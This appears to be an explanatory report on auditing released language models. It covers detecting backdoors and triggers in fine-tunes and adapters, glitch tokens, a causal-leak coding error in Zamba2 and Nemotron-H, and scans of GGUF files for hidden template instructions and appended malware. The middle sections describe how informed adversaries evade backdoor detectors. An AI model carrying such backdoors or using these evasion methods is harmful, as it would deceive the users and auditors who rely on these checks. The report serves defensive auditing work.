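Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted each detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector then correctly classified all 100 new adapters for its base model, 50 clean and 50 backdoored. No single statistic would have done as well. Kurtosis alone had an average AUC of 0.98 for Llama, but the best single statistic for the other two base models reached only about 0.83.

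This result doesn't rule out many false alarms. With no errors on 50 clean adapters for each base model, the false positive rate could still be as high as 5.8% per base model. Even pooling all 150 adapters only lowers that bound to about 2%.

### Could training differences explain the result?

A classifier can separate two groups by any difference between them, including one unrelated to backdoors. The adapters without backdoors in this experiment came from eight data sets, ranging from school mathematics to sentiment classification. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues don't state what clean data they used for the backdoored adapters. If it all came from one data set, the detector could have learned to recognise that data set.

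The test results partly rule out the possibility that the detector was only recognising data sets. The sound test adapters came from four of the eight data sets, and the detector flagged none of them, so it wasn't flagging adapters just because they were trained on one of those four. But all the test adapters resembled the ones used to fit the detector. None of the sound adapters had been trained on prompts containing the trigger phrase with normal answers. Such adapters would have shown whether the detector reacts to the backdoor or just to an unusual phrase in the training data.

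A further experiment linked part of the signal to the planted behaviour. For Llama, the researchers translated the strongest direction of the output projection into a ranked list of 20 words. A word related to the planted reply ranked 4.75 on average in adapters with the strongest backdoors and 20.35 in those with the weakest, where 21 meant that no such word was on the list. The detector also caught the weak backdoors, so it must have relied on other differences, possibly including training set-up.

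*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides a closer comparison, because its sound and backdoored adapters learned the same task from the same clean data in the same number of training steps. Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of each update by the square root of its number of entries, then measured how much the result varied across the adapter's 196 updates. This variation separated the two groups perfectly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights but not on one with 7 billion.

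| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Backdoored adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Average shift caused by the backdoor, in millionths | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among sound adapters, in millionths | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

On the larger model, the random seed affected the number more than the backdoor did. If an experimenter had trained all the clean adapters with one seed and all the backdoored ones with another, the number could have separated the two groups very well, mostly because of the seeds.

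Results also depend on the adapter's rank and the base model. Lelle's cut-off, chosen for rank-16 adapters, missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. On a small Llama model, the original statistic failed, with an AUC of 0.56, but four related statistics separated six adapters perfectly. That is weak evidence, because a statistic unrelated to the backdoor has at least a 10% chance of separating six adapters perfectly in one direction or the other, however they are divided between backdoored and clean.

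Even the perfect result on the 1.5-billion-weight model is weak evidence about false alarms, because the test included only four sound adapters. Making no errors on four adapters is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 53%. The backdoored adapters had also trained on extra examples that the sound ones lacked, so the statistic might also react to unusual training data that contains no backdoor.

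Training differences could therefore explain part of the 100% accuracy that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report, though their results don't show this. To use such a detector on Alder's adapters, an auditor would need to calibrate it on sound adapters with the same base and rank but many different seeds and tasks. The auditor could then use that one calibration set for a large family of adapters.

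### Making the model reveal its trigger

An auditor can run a model and try to recover the trigger, instead of learning what backdoored weights look like. In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner that does this without being given the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on three properties of backdoored models.

Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor. When a scanner prompts a model with only the special markers from its chat template, the model often produces fragments of its training text, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these outputs and picks out phrases that might be triggers.

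A trigger changes how a model processes a prompt. The model processes the trigger tokens almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so its attention weights form two triangles when plotted on a grid. The output also becomes more predictable. A poem can normally open in many ways, but after a trigger with a fixed response, nearly all the probability goes to that response.

Third, part of the trigger phrase often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough, so the scanner can succeed with an approximate match. It scores each candidate phrase on these signs and returns a ranked list.

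Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including some fine-tuned with LoRA. Its announcement reports a low false positive rate but gives no figure. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a result in which a method matching the scanner's description detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

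The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that is available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for instance, can produce many different outputs, so it is harder to reconstruct. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

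The first step fails if the model hasn't memorised its backdoor examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to the meaning or tone of a prompt, such as an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase.

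Another proposed test trains a second model to imitate the suspect. The auditor runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and records its activations, the numbers its layers pass on. The auditor then trains a public model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's. Because the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, this second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then looks for new prompts on which the two models' activations differ.

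Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored each ranking, with 1 meaning that the groups most closely related to the backdoor came first, in the right order. The score was 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor, compared with an average of 0.18 for random rankings. For a backdoor with a fixed trigger string, it was 0.40, compared with 0.17. The test depends on having prompts close enough to the trigger, and the researchers had specified a few such groups by hand. An auditor who didn't think of a related topic might see nothing unusual.

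The most direct way to search for a backdoor is to try many candidate triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested this on backdoors in six instruction-tuned language models, trying one token at a time and measuring how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. Where the backdoor worked, the search could recover a one-token trigger, and no token stood out to the same degree in a matching model without a backdoor. Longer triggers are much harder to find this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs.

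A token that makes a model misbehave may be a planted trigger or just an effective jailbreak. *ToxScreen* selects candidate tokens by their success rate, then uses curvature, a measure of how sharply a function bends around a point, to help decide which are backdoors. A model with many effective jailbreaks still has a safety problem, but the cause may be weak post-training rather than a planted backdoor.

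Lelle also ran his adapters with a set of phrases placed before each prompt. One of his measures picks out phrases with an unusually large effect. Its cut-off for the 1.5-billion-weight model also separated the one sound adapter from the six backdoored ones he checked on the 7-billion-weight model, where the weight statistic had failed. The results depended heavily on the choice of phrases. A backdoor triggered by a reference to one document in a series of internet standards responded to references to other documents in the series 96% of the time, but to similar references from other organisations only 17% of the time. The measure failed entirely with a different trigger made of common words.

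### Comparing a fine-tune with its base

If the base model is public, the auditor can examine what fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The simplest looks for words that the fine-tuned model is more likely than the base model to produce on ordinary text. Another averages the difference in activations between the two models. A third subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the strongest directions in the difference, as the LoRA detector does with *BA*.

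The researchers interpret a direction by using it to rank all the tokens in the vocabulary. If a model was trained to steer conversations towards whales, "whale" should come near the top. The final layer uses a matrix *U* to convert its activations into a score for every token, so the simplest method multiplies the direction *v* by *U*. This treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it came from the end. A better approximation is *UJv*, where the matrix *J* describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer on average. Both formulas leave out a rescaling step.

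With a refined estimate of *J*, the weight comparison ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings. The settings covered fixed replies, a topic worked into normal answers, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person. These results measure how informative the rankings are, not how well a detector performs, because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice it among other words that had changed for harmless reasons.

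For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent successes were not detections. In one case, a method ranked the trigger first or second, but did the same for the control, which had learned to recognise the phrase without learning any hidden behaviour. The published tests of the LoRA detector lacked such controls. A model fine-tuned on a company's product names could look as suspicious as a backdoored one, so the auditor has to run the model with a candidate phrase to see whether the phrase changes its behaviour.

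Khilar's method looks for the trigger itself in the weights of a fine-tune's early layers. For every token *t* in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the weight changes act on that token, giving a score *sₜ*. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tunes of the same base tend to amplify the same tokens. For two unrelated sound fine-tunes, the scores correlated at 0.78. The method therefore compares each score with the scores from a few sound fine-tunes of the same base:

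*zₜ* = (*sₜ* − *μₜ*) / *dₜ*,

where *μₜ* and *dₜ* are the mean and standard deviation of token *t*'s score among the sound fine-tunes. If a token scores 5 in the suspect but averages 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, *z* is only 0.5. Another token might score 2 where the average is 1 and the standard deviation 0.1, which gives a *z* of 10.

In one test, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before building the test backdoors, and it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. This result gives 95% confidence that the success rate on similar backdoors is at least 81%. However, the task was artificial, and the experiments provide no evidence about models with much more than a billion weights. A version of the method adapted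 for detection flagged none of six models without planted backdoors, but six is too few to show that false alarms are rare.

The method finds a trace of the trigger, but not necessarily the part of the model that makes the backdoor work. After Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. An auditor who used the trace to repair the model would probably leave the backdoor in place.

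Comparing a model with its base also misses any defect the base already has. Subtracting Alder's weights from Alder-Law's leaves only the law firm's changes, so a backdoor in Alder cancels out, even though Alder-Law has inherited it. The auditor has to test Alder with a method that needs no clean base, such as Microsoft's scanner. Because Alder-Duo contains each publisher's changes at only half strength, the auditor should also compare Alder-Law and Alder-Clinic with Alder separately. These comparisons require the right base, and model cards often don't name one.

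### Adversaries who know the method

Most of these experiments use backdoors that were not designed to evade the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to their method. An adversary who knows how a detector works can make it considerably less effective. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that one kind of evasion defeated comparisons of outputs and activations but not of weights, while another defeated only comparisons of weights, so no single method withstood both. When Khilar tested his statistic against an adversary who knew it, recovery fell to zero while the backdoor worked as well as before.

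In a more encouraging result, Haselhorst and colleagues found that the adversary they tested could not hide the backdoor from their method without weakening the backdoor. They tried only one natural strategy for hiding it, so others might still work.

Combining methods that depend on different evidence should make evasion harder, since the adversary has to defeat all of them at once, but these experiments don't show how much harder. Khilar summarises cryptographic work showing that, for some kinds of network, an adversary who can set the weights directly can create a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will find. Those proofs don't cover an adversary who can only fine-tune a model on chosen data, which is the case tested in most experiments with language models.

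## Faults found in released weights and model code

Tests of public models have also found defects that nobody planted. Researchers traced the cause in two cases. One was a set of vocabulary entries that a model had barely learned, and the other was an error in model code that lets later words in a text affect how the model processes earlier ones.

### How vocabulary entries go unlearned

Most language models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring entries that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. The developer then trains the model, often on different text. A string that was common in the sample but is rare in the training data becomes an under-trained token, like the serial string in Alder's vocabulary.

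A string can become a vocabulary entry even if few documents in the sample contain it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several such entries to their sources in StarCoder2, a coding model whose developers published the tokenizer's data. One document that repeated a very long variable name produced several entries, and a file of word-game solutions produced others in Swiss German dialect.

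Byte-pair encoding also leaves rarely used fragments in a tokenizer's vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer had to create an entry for "TheNitrome" before it could create one for "TheNitromeFan". Both entries remain, but the tokenizer uses the longer one wherever the full name occurs, so the model rarely receives the shorter one as input.

A model given an under-trained token may produce garbled text or answer a different question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked an older OpenAI model about "TheNitrome", and it described curry dishes. When they added a space to the name, the tokenizer split it into ordinary pieces, and the model correctly described a game studio.

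Developers often reuse a tokenizer because building one takes work and a familiar one fits existing software. Models that share a tokenizer share its odd entries, even if they have no weights in common, but whether a model has learned a given entry depends on its own training data. Land and Bartolo confirmed the token "SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2. Both models reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, but the token was not among the confirmed cases in GPT-2. An auditor who finds a bad entry in one model therefore has good reason to test it in every other model with that tokenizer, but has to confirm the fault in each one.

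### Finding the entries in the weights

Land and Bartolo's method removes entries that it can't test, ranks the rest by their weights, and prompts the model with the most suspicious ones.

The first step converts each token to text and tokenizes that text again. If a different token comes out, ordinary text can never produce the original, and the method lists it separately as unreachable. It also sets aside tokens that contain only part of a character, because they can't be put into a prompt as text.

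The ranking depends on whether the model is "tied", meaning that it uses one table of weights both to read tokens and to predict them. An untied model has two tables. As in Alder's case, the input row of a token that never occurs keeps its small starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developer used weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step. The indicator is the row's length,

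‖*e*‖ = √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e_d*²),

and the shortest rows are the most suspicious.

This doesn't work for a tied model, because training changes every row used for prediction at every step. If *h* is the model's final activation at some position and *pᵢ* the probability it gives to token *i*, a step of size *η* changes the row of any token that is not the correct answer by

−*ηpᵢh*.

A token that never occurs is never the correct answer, so each step pushes its row away from *h*. Over many steps, the rows of all such tokens drift in roughly the same direction. The auditor can find that direction by averaging the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later use or bytes that never occur in standard text. With *u* for this average, the indicator is the cosine distance,

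1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖‖*u*‖),

which is 0 for a row pointing the same way as *u*.

Suppose rows have only two numbers and the known unused rows are (−3, 1) and (−1, −1), so *u* is (−2, 0). A candidate with the row (−5, 0.5) has a distance of 0.005 and is highly suspicious. A candidate with the row (1, 2) has a distance of 1.45 and is probably an ordinary token.

Neither indicator has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each vocabulary with three prompts. One shows a device that repeats its input exactly, another asks what a phrase means in a format where the answer repeats the phrase, and the third repeats the candidate token many times. An ordinary token is easy to predict in all three. The model generated three tokens after each prompt, and the researchers recorded the highest probability it gave the candidate. They applied a strict test,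 confirming a token as under-trained only if that probability never reached 1%.

The researchers checked the ranking on OLMo, a model with public training data. Both indicators tracked how often each token occurred in training, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. The researchers also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191, of which 175 (92%) were in the top 2% of the ranking.

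The row-length indicator depends on how the developer applied weight decay. An earlier version of OLMo was trained without weight decay on these rows, so the researchers had to use the output table instead.

### What the 2024 tests found

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested. The table groups the models by tokenizer. Its counts are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced most of these models.

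| Tokenizer | Tokens tested per model | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 999 | GPT-2 Medium 49, GPT-2 XL 67, Phi-2 103, GPT-J 6B 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | 993 | GPT-NeoX 20B 10, Pythia 6.7B 14, OLMo v1.7 7B 178 |
| OpenAI's cl100k, modified or extended | 1,997 to 2,968 | StableLM2 12B 138, Llama3 70B 462, Llama3 8B 556, Qwen1.5 72B Chat 2,047, Qwen1.5 32B 2,450 |
| Llama2 | 639 | Llama2 7B 20, Llama2 70B 32 |
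| Mistral | 637 | Mixtral 8x7B 44, Mistral 7B v0.3 53 |
| Command R | 5,012 | Command R+ 75, Command R 306 |
| Gemma | 5,117 | Gemma 7B 800, Gemma 2B 3,161 |
| Others, one model each | 957 to 1,280 | Jamba v0.1 6, Rakuten 7B 66, StarCoder2 15B 128, Yi 9B 245 |

The effect of mismatched data is clearest in the GPT-NeoX group. GPT-NeoX's tokenizer and model were both trained on the Pile, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and 178 tokens failed (175 in the separate check described above). The two models differ in other ways too, but GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, also have more failed tokens than the GPT-2 models.

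The counts for Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2B are probably too low. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tested candidates failed, so many more failures probably lie just outside the top 2%. Gemma 2B had four times as many failures as Gemma 7B, though both use the same tokenizer, which is another reason not to apply one model's count to another.

Checking the vocabularies also exposed faults in tools. Command R had more than 1,400 emoji entries that its tokenizer could not produce from ordinary text. Several odd entries for the English flag came from an open-source program that extracts text from Wikipedia and had converted pictures of flags into emojis incorrectly. Any model trained on text from that program could have the same entries. Land and Bartolo submitted a correction, which the program's maintainers released.

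### Searching by uncertainty

Row length and direction are indirect signs, and a model can mishandle a token whose row looks normal. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, searched for tokens that make the model uncertain. They asked a model to repeat a token *t* and measured the entropy of its next prediction,

*H*(*t*) = −Σ *p_v* ln *p_v*,

where *p_v* is the probability of each token *v* in the vocabulary. If the model is sure of its answer, the entropy is close to 0. If it spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the entropy is 4.6.

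To avoid running the model on every token, GlitchMiner starts at one token, *t*₀, and uses the gradient *g* of the entropy to estimate the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours:

*H*(*t*) ≈ *H*(*t*₀) + *g* · (*e_t* − *e*_{*t*₀}).

If the entropy at *t*₀ is 2.0, the gradient is (0.5, −1) and a neighbour's row differs from that of *t*₀ by (0.2, −0.3), the neighbour's estimated entropy is 2.0 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 2.4. The method runs the model on the eight neighbours with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts.

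Wu and colleagues compared GlitchMiner's search with Land and Bartolo's older ranking on ten models from 2023 and 2024. Among the first 2,000 tokens each method picked, GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens per model and the older ranking found 886. GlitchMiner found more on nine of the ten models, with its largest lead on Llama-2-7B-chat (532 against 186). The older ranking found slightly more on Qwen2.5-7B. It is still a sensible first test, because it ranks a whole vocabulary from the weights without running the model.

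### Repairing tokens without retraining

Newer models still mishandle some of their tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.7. They asked each model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, three tasks that Li, Liu and colleagues had introduced in 2024. The models failed at least one task for between 12% and 20% of the tokens.

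Many of the tokens that Tang and colleagues call glitch tokens are probably not under-trained. A model receives a token as a single number, not as letters, so it may fail to spell a token that it has seen very often. On the repetition task alone, 9% of Llama-3.1-8B's entries fail, but one wrong answer is enough to fail. Land and Bartolo's tests, which typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, had a much stricter requirement, a probability below 1% in three prompts. Tang and colleagues' figures therefore don't show that the problem has grown since those tests.

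Stopping the tokenizer from building glitch tokens can cause more failures than it fixes. Tang and colleagues deleted the rule that joins the last two pieces of each glitch token, so that the model receives smaller pieces instead. In Qwen3.8-27B this repaired 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, and because normal tokens are far more numerous, total failures rose. For instance, without the rule that builds "rastructure", the tokenizer can no longer build the token "Infrastructure", which had worked well.

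GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces the bad token afterwards. For each glitch token, it looks for other sequences of tokens that spell the same text, and scores the most promising ones on 12 test questions:

*U* = *F*/12 − 2*R*/*m* − 0.02*a*/8,

where *F* is the number of failed questions that the replacement fixes, *m* the number that the model answered correctly before, *R* the number of those that it now gets wrong, and *a* the number of tokens added. Suppose a model originally answers 4 of the 12 correctly. A replacement that fixes seven, breaks one and adds two tokens scores 0.58 − 0.50 − 0.005, or about 0.08. One that fixes six, breaks none and adds one token scores about 0.50 and wins. The winner must also pass separate questions before it enters a table of replacements. When the model is in use, a program looks up each token in this table and swaps the bad ones.

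The method repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 71% for the best competing method, which adds trained weights to the model. It broke no normal tokens because it is designed never to replace them. Replacing a glitch token can still affect the rest of an answer. Among 489 standard benchmark questions where a replacement occurred, five answers changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong.

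The benefit was smaller in more realistic tasks. When glitch tokens appeared in questions about named things, sentences to copy and names in computer code, the repair raised average accuracy from 45% to 68%. Some tokens can't be repaired this way because they have no other spelling made up of normal tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, this was true of 5% of the glitch tokens.

Each table works only with one tokenizer and one set of weights. Alder-Law and Alder-Clinic have the same under-trained token but would need separate tables, because their training may have changed how they handle the replacement pieces. Building a table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors. The table is also separate from the released file, so anyone who downloads the model without it still gets the defect.

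### Information from later positions

A language model should predict each token only from the tokens before it. But during training it receives a whole passage at once and predicts every next token in parallel. If the code lets information about the fifth token reach the fourth position, the model can use the token it is supposed to predict. Its training results may then look better, but the advantage disappears when it generates text, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

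In most models, positions exchange information only through attention, and a table called a mask blocks each position from using later ones. Developers therefore often check only the mask. Many newer models combine attention with other methods, such as state-space layers, which have no attention mask and pass a running summary of the text from one position to the next.

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, introduced a test in August 2026 that works for both kinds of layer. The auditor runs the model on two sequences that differ only in the last token and records the output of every layer. For each layer *ℓ*, the test finds the largest difference at any earlier position:

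Δ*_ℓ* = max over *t* < *T* of |*h_ℓ*(*t*) − *h′_ℓ*(*t*)|,

where *T* is the number of tokens, and *h* and *h′* are the layer's outputs for the two sequences. In a sound model, the earlier positions can't be affected by the last token, so every Δ is zero. The first layer with a difference above a small threshold, here one millionth, is where the leak begins.

A toy model with three layers and five tokens shows how this works. The first sequence has the token values 2, 5, 1, 3 and 4, and the second is the same except that it ends in 9. Layers 1 and 3 add up all values so far, which is allowed. Layer 2 is faulty because it averages each position with the next one (the last position keeps its value).

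| | First sequence | Second sequence | Largest difference in positions 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2, 5, 1, 3, **4** | 2, 5, 1, 3, **9** | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 2, 7, 8, 11, 15 | 2, 7, 8, 11, 20 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 4.5, 7.5, 9.5, 13, 15 | 4.5, 7.5, 9.5, 15.5, 20 | 2.5 |
| Layer 3 | 4.5, 12, 21.5, 34.5, 49.5 | 4.5, 12, 21.5, 37, 57 | 2.5 |

The fourth position differs after layers 2 and 3, but layer 3 has no fault and only passes on the error from layer 2. The test reports the first layer with a difference, so it correctly identifies layer 2.

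### How the test compares with other checks

Kim and colleagues inserted eight kinds of fault at three depths in each of eight public models, for a total of 192 trials. The test identified the right layer in every trial, and none of the eight models showed a difference before the researchers inserted a fault. Inspecting the attention masks revealed none of the faults.

Mask inspection scored zero because the researchers inserted every fault into a layer's output and left the masks correct. The score therefore doesn't measure how often mask inspection fails in practice, but it does show that a model with correct masks can leak. Two of the eight models had no attention masks.

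On 96 of these faults, in four models, the researchers also tried other checks:

| Check | Faults detected | Faults traced to the right layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix test | 96 | 96 |
| Gradients, which measure how strongly a later token affects earlier positions | 96 | 96 |
| Comparing only the model's final outputs for the two sequences | 96 | 0 |
| Shuffling later text and checking whether earlier predictions change | 71 | 0 |
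| Inspecting attention masks | 0 | 0 |

Comparing a model's final outputs is simpler than the prefix test and is enough for an auditor who only needs to know whether the model leaks. The prefix test also shows a programmer where to look for the leak. Gradients do this equally well, but they need more memory and don't work with some compressed models.

The inserted faults were strong. With weaker ones, the test still detected a leak but sometimes placed it in a layer after the faulty one. In LFM2-1.2B, it placed the leak three layers too late for every fault at a tenth of the original strength or less, and the researchers don't know why.

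A result of zero can also mean that the test isn't working. Kim and colleagues found no difference at any layer in three Falcon-H1 models, but they also found none after inserting faults. As loaded on their computer, the models gave the same output whatever the input. Without the inserted faults as a positive control, Kim and colleagues would have reported all three models as sound.

### The same error in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H

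All 192 trials used sequences of 48 tokens, which were too short to expose a real fault. Many state-space layers divide a text into chunks of fixed length, process each chunk, and pass a summary, called the state, to the next. Zyphra's Zamba2-1.2B uses chunks of 256 tokens, the default for this kind of model according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B uses chunks of 128. A sequence of 48 tokens fits into one chunk, so the code never passes a state between chunks, and an error in that step has no effect.

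Kim and colleagues found the error by reading code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, contained six versions of this calculation. Four handled the chunks correctly, including the reference version for Mamba2. The versions for Zamba2 and Nemotron-H had the same three faulty lines, identical down to the spacing. The researchers had already found the leak in Zamba2 but had not yet tested Nemotron-H, so they could predict from the code that it would leak too.

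The prediction was right. When they changed the last token, Nemotron-H's earlier positions responded as follows:

| Sequence length | Largest difference at earlier positions |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0 |
| 127 | 0 |
| 128 | 0 |
| 192 | 0.74 |
| 256 | 0.31 |
| 384 | 0.32 |

In Zamba2, changing the token at position 400 altered the outputs from position 256 onwards. Positions count from 0, so 256 is the first position of the second chunk. A 257-token sequence still passes the test, because its second chunk contains only the last token, which the test changes and excludes from the comparison. The auditor needs a sequence that extends well into the second chunk.

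The faulty lines of code sum a table along the wrong axis. Each entry in the table is a decay factor, which measures how much of one chunk's state survives until a later chunk. To calculate the state that enters a chunk, the code should add contributions from earlier chunks. Instead, it adds the decay factors from that point forward, which depend on later tokens.

In a simplified case with two chunks, the first chunk ends with a state of 10, and a share *d* of this state would survive to the end of the second chunk. The second chunk should start with 10, but the faulty code starts it with 10 × (1 + *d*). The value of *d* depends on every token in the second chunk, including the last. If changing that token lowers *d* from 0.5 to 0.4, the starting state falls from 15 to 14, which can change the output at every position in the chunk. The fault does not affect the first chunk because it always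 starts with a state of zero, which stays zero when multiplied.

Kim and colleagues replaced the faulty lines with Mamba2's version. The difference in Zamba2 fell from 0.011 to exactly zero, and the differences in Nemotron-H at lengths 192 and 384 also fell to exactly zero. Since they changed nothing else, this is strong evidence that the faulty lines caused the whole leak.

The researchers also found differences of about 0.00001 in a Jamba and a Granite model. To see whether these were leaks, they changed the later input by increasing amounts. In Zamba2, the earlier positions responded more strongly as the change grew, but in the other two models the response stayed about the same. The researchers concluded that rounding errors had caused the differences in Jamba and Granite.

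### Whether the weights are affected

The experiments show that the released reference code contains an error. A Zamba2 model with random weights leaked from the same position as the published model, so the leak doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

Kim and colleagues' findings don't show whether the error affected the original training. The Transformers library can run the affected layers with ordinary PyTorch code, which contains the error, or with optional packages of faster code for graphics processors. Kim and colleagues could not install the faster code, so they did not test it. If the developers trained their models with correct code, the weights are sound and the PyTorch version runs them incorrectly. If they trained with the same error, the weights may have adapted to it, and correcting the code could change the models' behaviour in unexpected ways. Settling this would require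 the developers' training code or records.

In either case, the error matters to people who use the PyTorch version, including anyone who runs the models without a graphics processor. Test scores on texts longer than one chunk may be wrong, though the researchers measured the leak and not its effect on scores. Anyone who fine-tunes Zamba2 with this code also trains the new model with the leak, and correcting the library later would not undo that training. Installing the faster packages may not be enough, because Hugging Face's documentation lists a setting for one combined fast version that is off by default. An auditor should therefore record which code actually ran.

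### One shared error and no estimate of its frequency

Kim and colleagues tested about 20 models and found the leak in two, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, but they decline to estimate how common such errors are. They chose the models for variety of design, not at random. Even in a random sample, two faulty models out of 20 would be compatible with a rate from about 1% to 32%. The faulty code is also identical in both models, so the two cases amount to a single error. The models come from different companies and have different weights, so a family tree based on weights would not have connected them.

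Some of the clean results are provisional. The researchers' method of inserting faults did not work on every design, so they could not always confirm that the test would have detected a leak. Several other models needed custom graphics code that the researchers could not install, and errors may be more common in such code.

Kim and colleagues reported the Zamba2 error to the maintainers of Transformers with a proposed correction, and disclosed the Nemotron-H error in their paper. No independent replication or reply from the maintainers is known. The paper includes the faulty lines and the correction, so other researchers could check the result by running either model twice.

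## Scans of whole model repositories

Kim and colleagues ran about 20 models to look for a coding error. Other researchers and security firms have scanned hundreds of thousands of models, sometimes millions, but they read only a small part of each one and seldom run any. They mostly check the file layout, the loading code, and the chat template.

Many of the problems these scans find are harmful code or instructions that an attacker added after training to the files around a working model's weights, before uploading the result. The weights themselves may be sound, so these findings are poor evidence of how often training goes wrong. A clean scan also doesn't rule out a backdoor in the weights. Finding one requires the detectors described earlier.

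### Why scanners seldom run the models

People who run language models on their own computers usually download them as GGUF files, each of which can hold a model's weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template. In November 2026, Hugging Face had 226,310 GGUF repositories with 2.56 petabytes of weights, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). Downloading them all at one gigabit per second would take about 237 days. The settings and template are at the start of the file, so a scanner can request just that part. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey of templates in public GGUF files, requested only about the first 20 MB of each file. At the same speed, downloading 20 MB from one file per repository would take about ten hours.

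Loading an unknown model can also be dangerous. Many older models use pickle, a Python format for saving objects, and a pickle file can make Python run any command as it loads. A scanner that reads the file without loading it avoids this risk.

Running a model might not reveal harmful instructions in its template, because they may appear only when the user's message contains a certain phrase. A program that reads the template can find both the phrase and the instructions.

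### What a scanner can read in a GGUF file

The beginning of a GGUF file lists the position and size of every tensor, or block of weights. If the data section starts at byte *S*, and tensor *i* starts *oᵢ* bytes into it and takes up *nᵢ* bytes, the model data ends at

*E* = *S* + max(*oᵢ* + *nᵢ*).

Suppose the data section starts at 6 MB, and the last tensor starts 1,094 MB into it and takes up 100 MB. The model data then ends at 1,200 MB. If the file is 1,211 MB long, someone has added 11 MB that doesn't belong to the model. The scanner can detect this from the header and the file's length, without reading any weights.

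In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) explains that common programs for running GGUF files ignore anything after the last tensor, so the model works normally and the user gets no warning. Safetensors, another common format, doesn't have this weakness because its loader rejects a file unless the tensors fill it exactly.

The chat template is harder to judge because it is a small program, written in the Jinja2 language, that can add text the user never sees. Legitimate templates do this too. For example, the one in ggml-org's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-GGUF* adds instructions on how to call outside tools whenever a conversation includes them. A rule that flagged every hidden instruction would flag this template, so someone has to check what the instructions are for.

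### The stages of a scan

The auditor starts by listing every repository and recording the version of its files, because publishers can change them later. The auditor then reads the headers or other metadata. For some models, a single response from Hugging Face's programming interface contains the architecture and the full template. But the interface returns the template of only one arbitrary GGUF file per repository, according to the documentation of *Chat Template Editor*, a tool built on it. If an attacker altered one file out of ten, a scan that relied on the interface could miss it.

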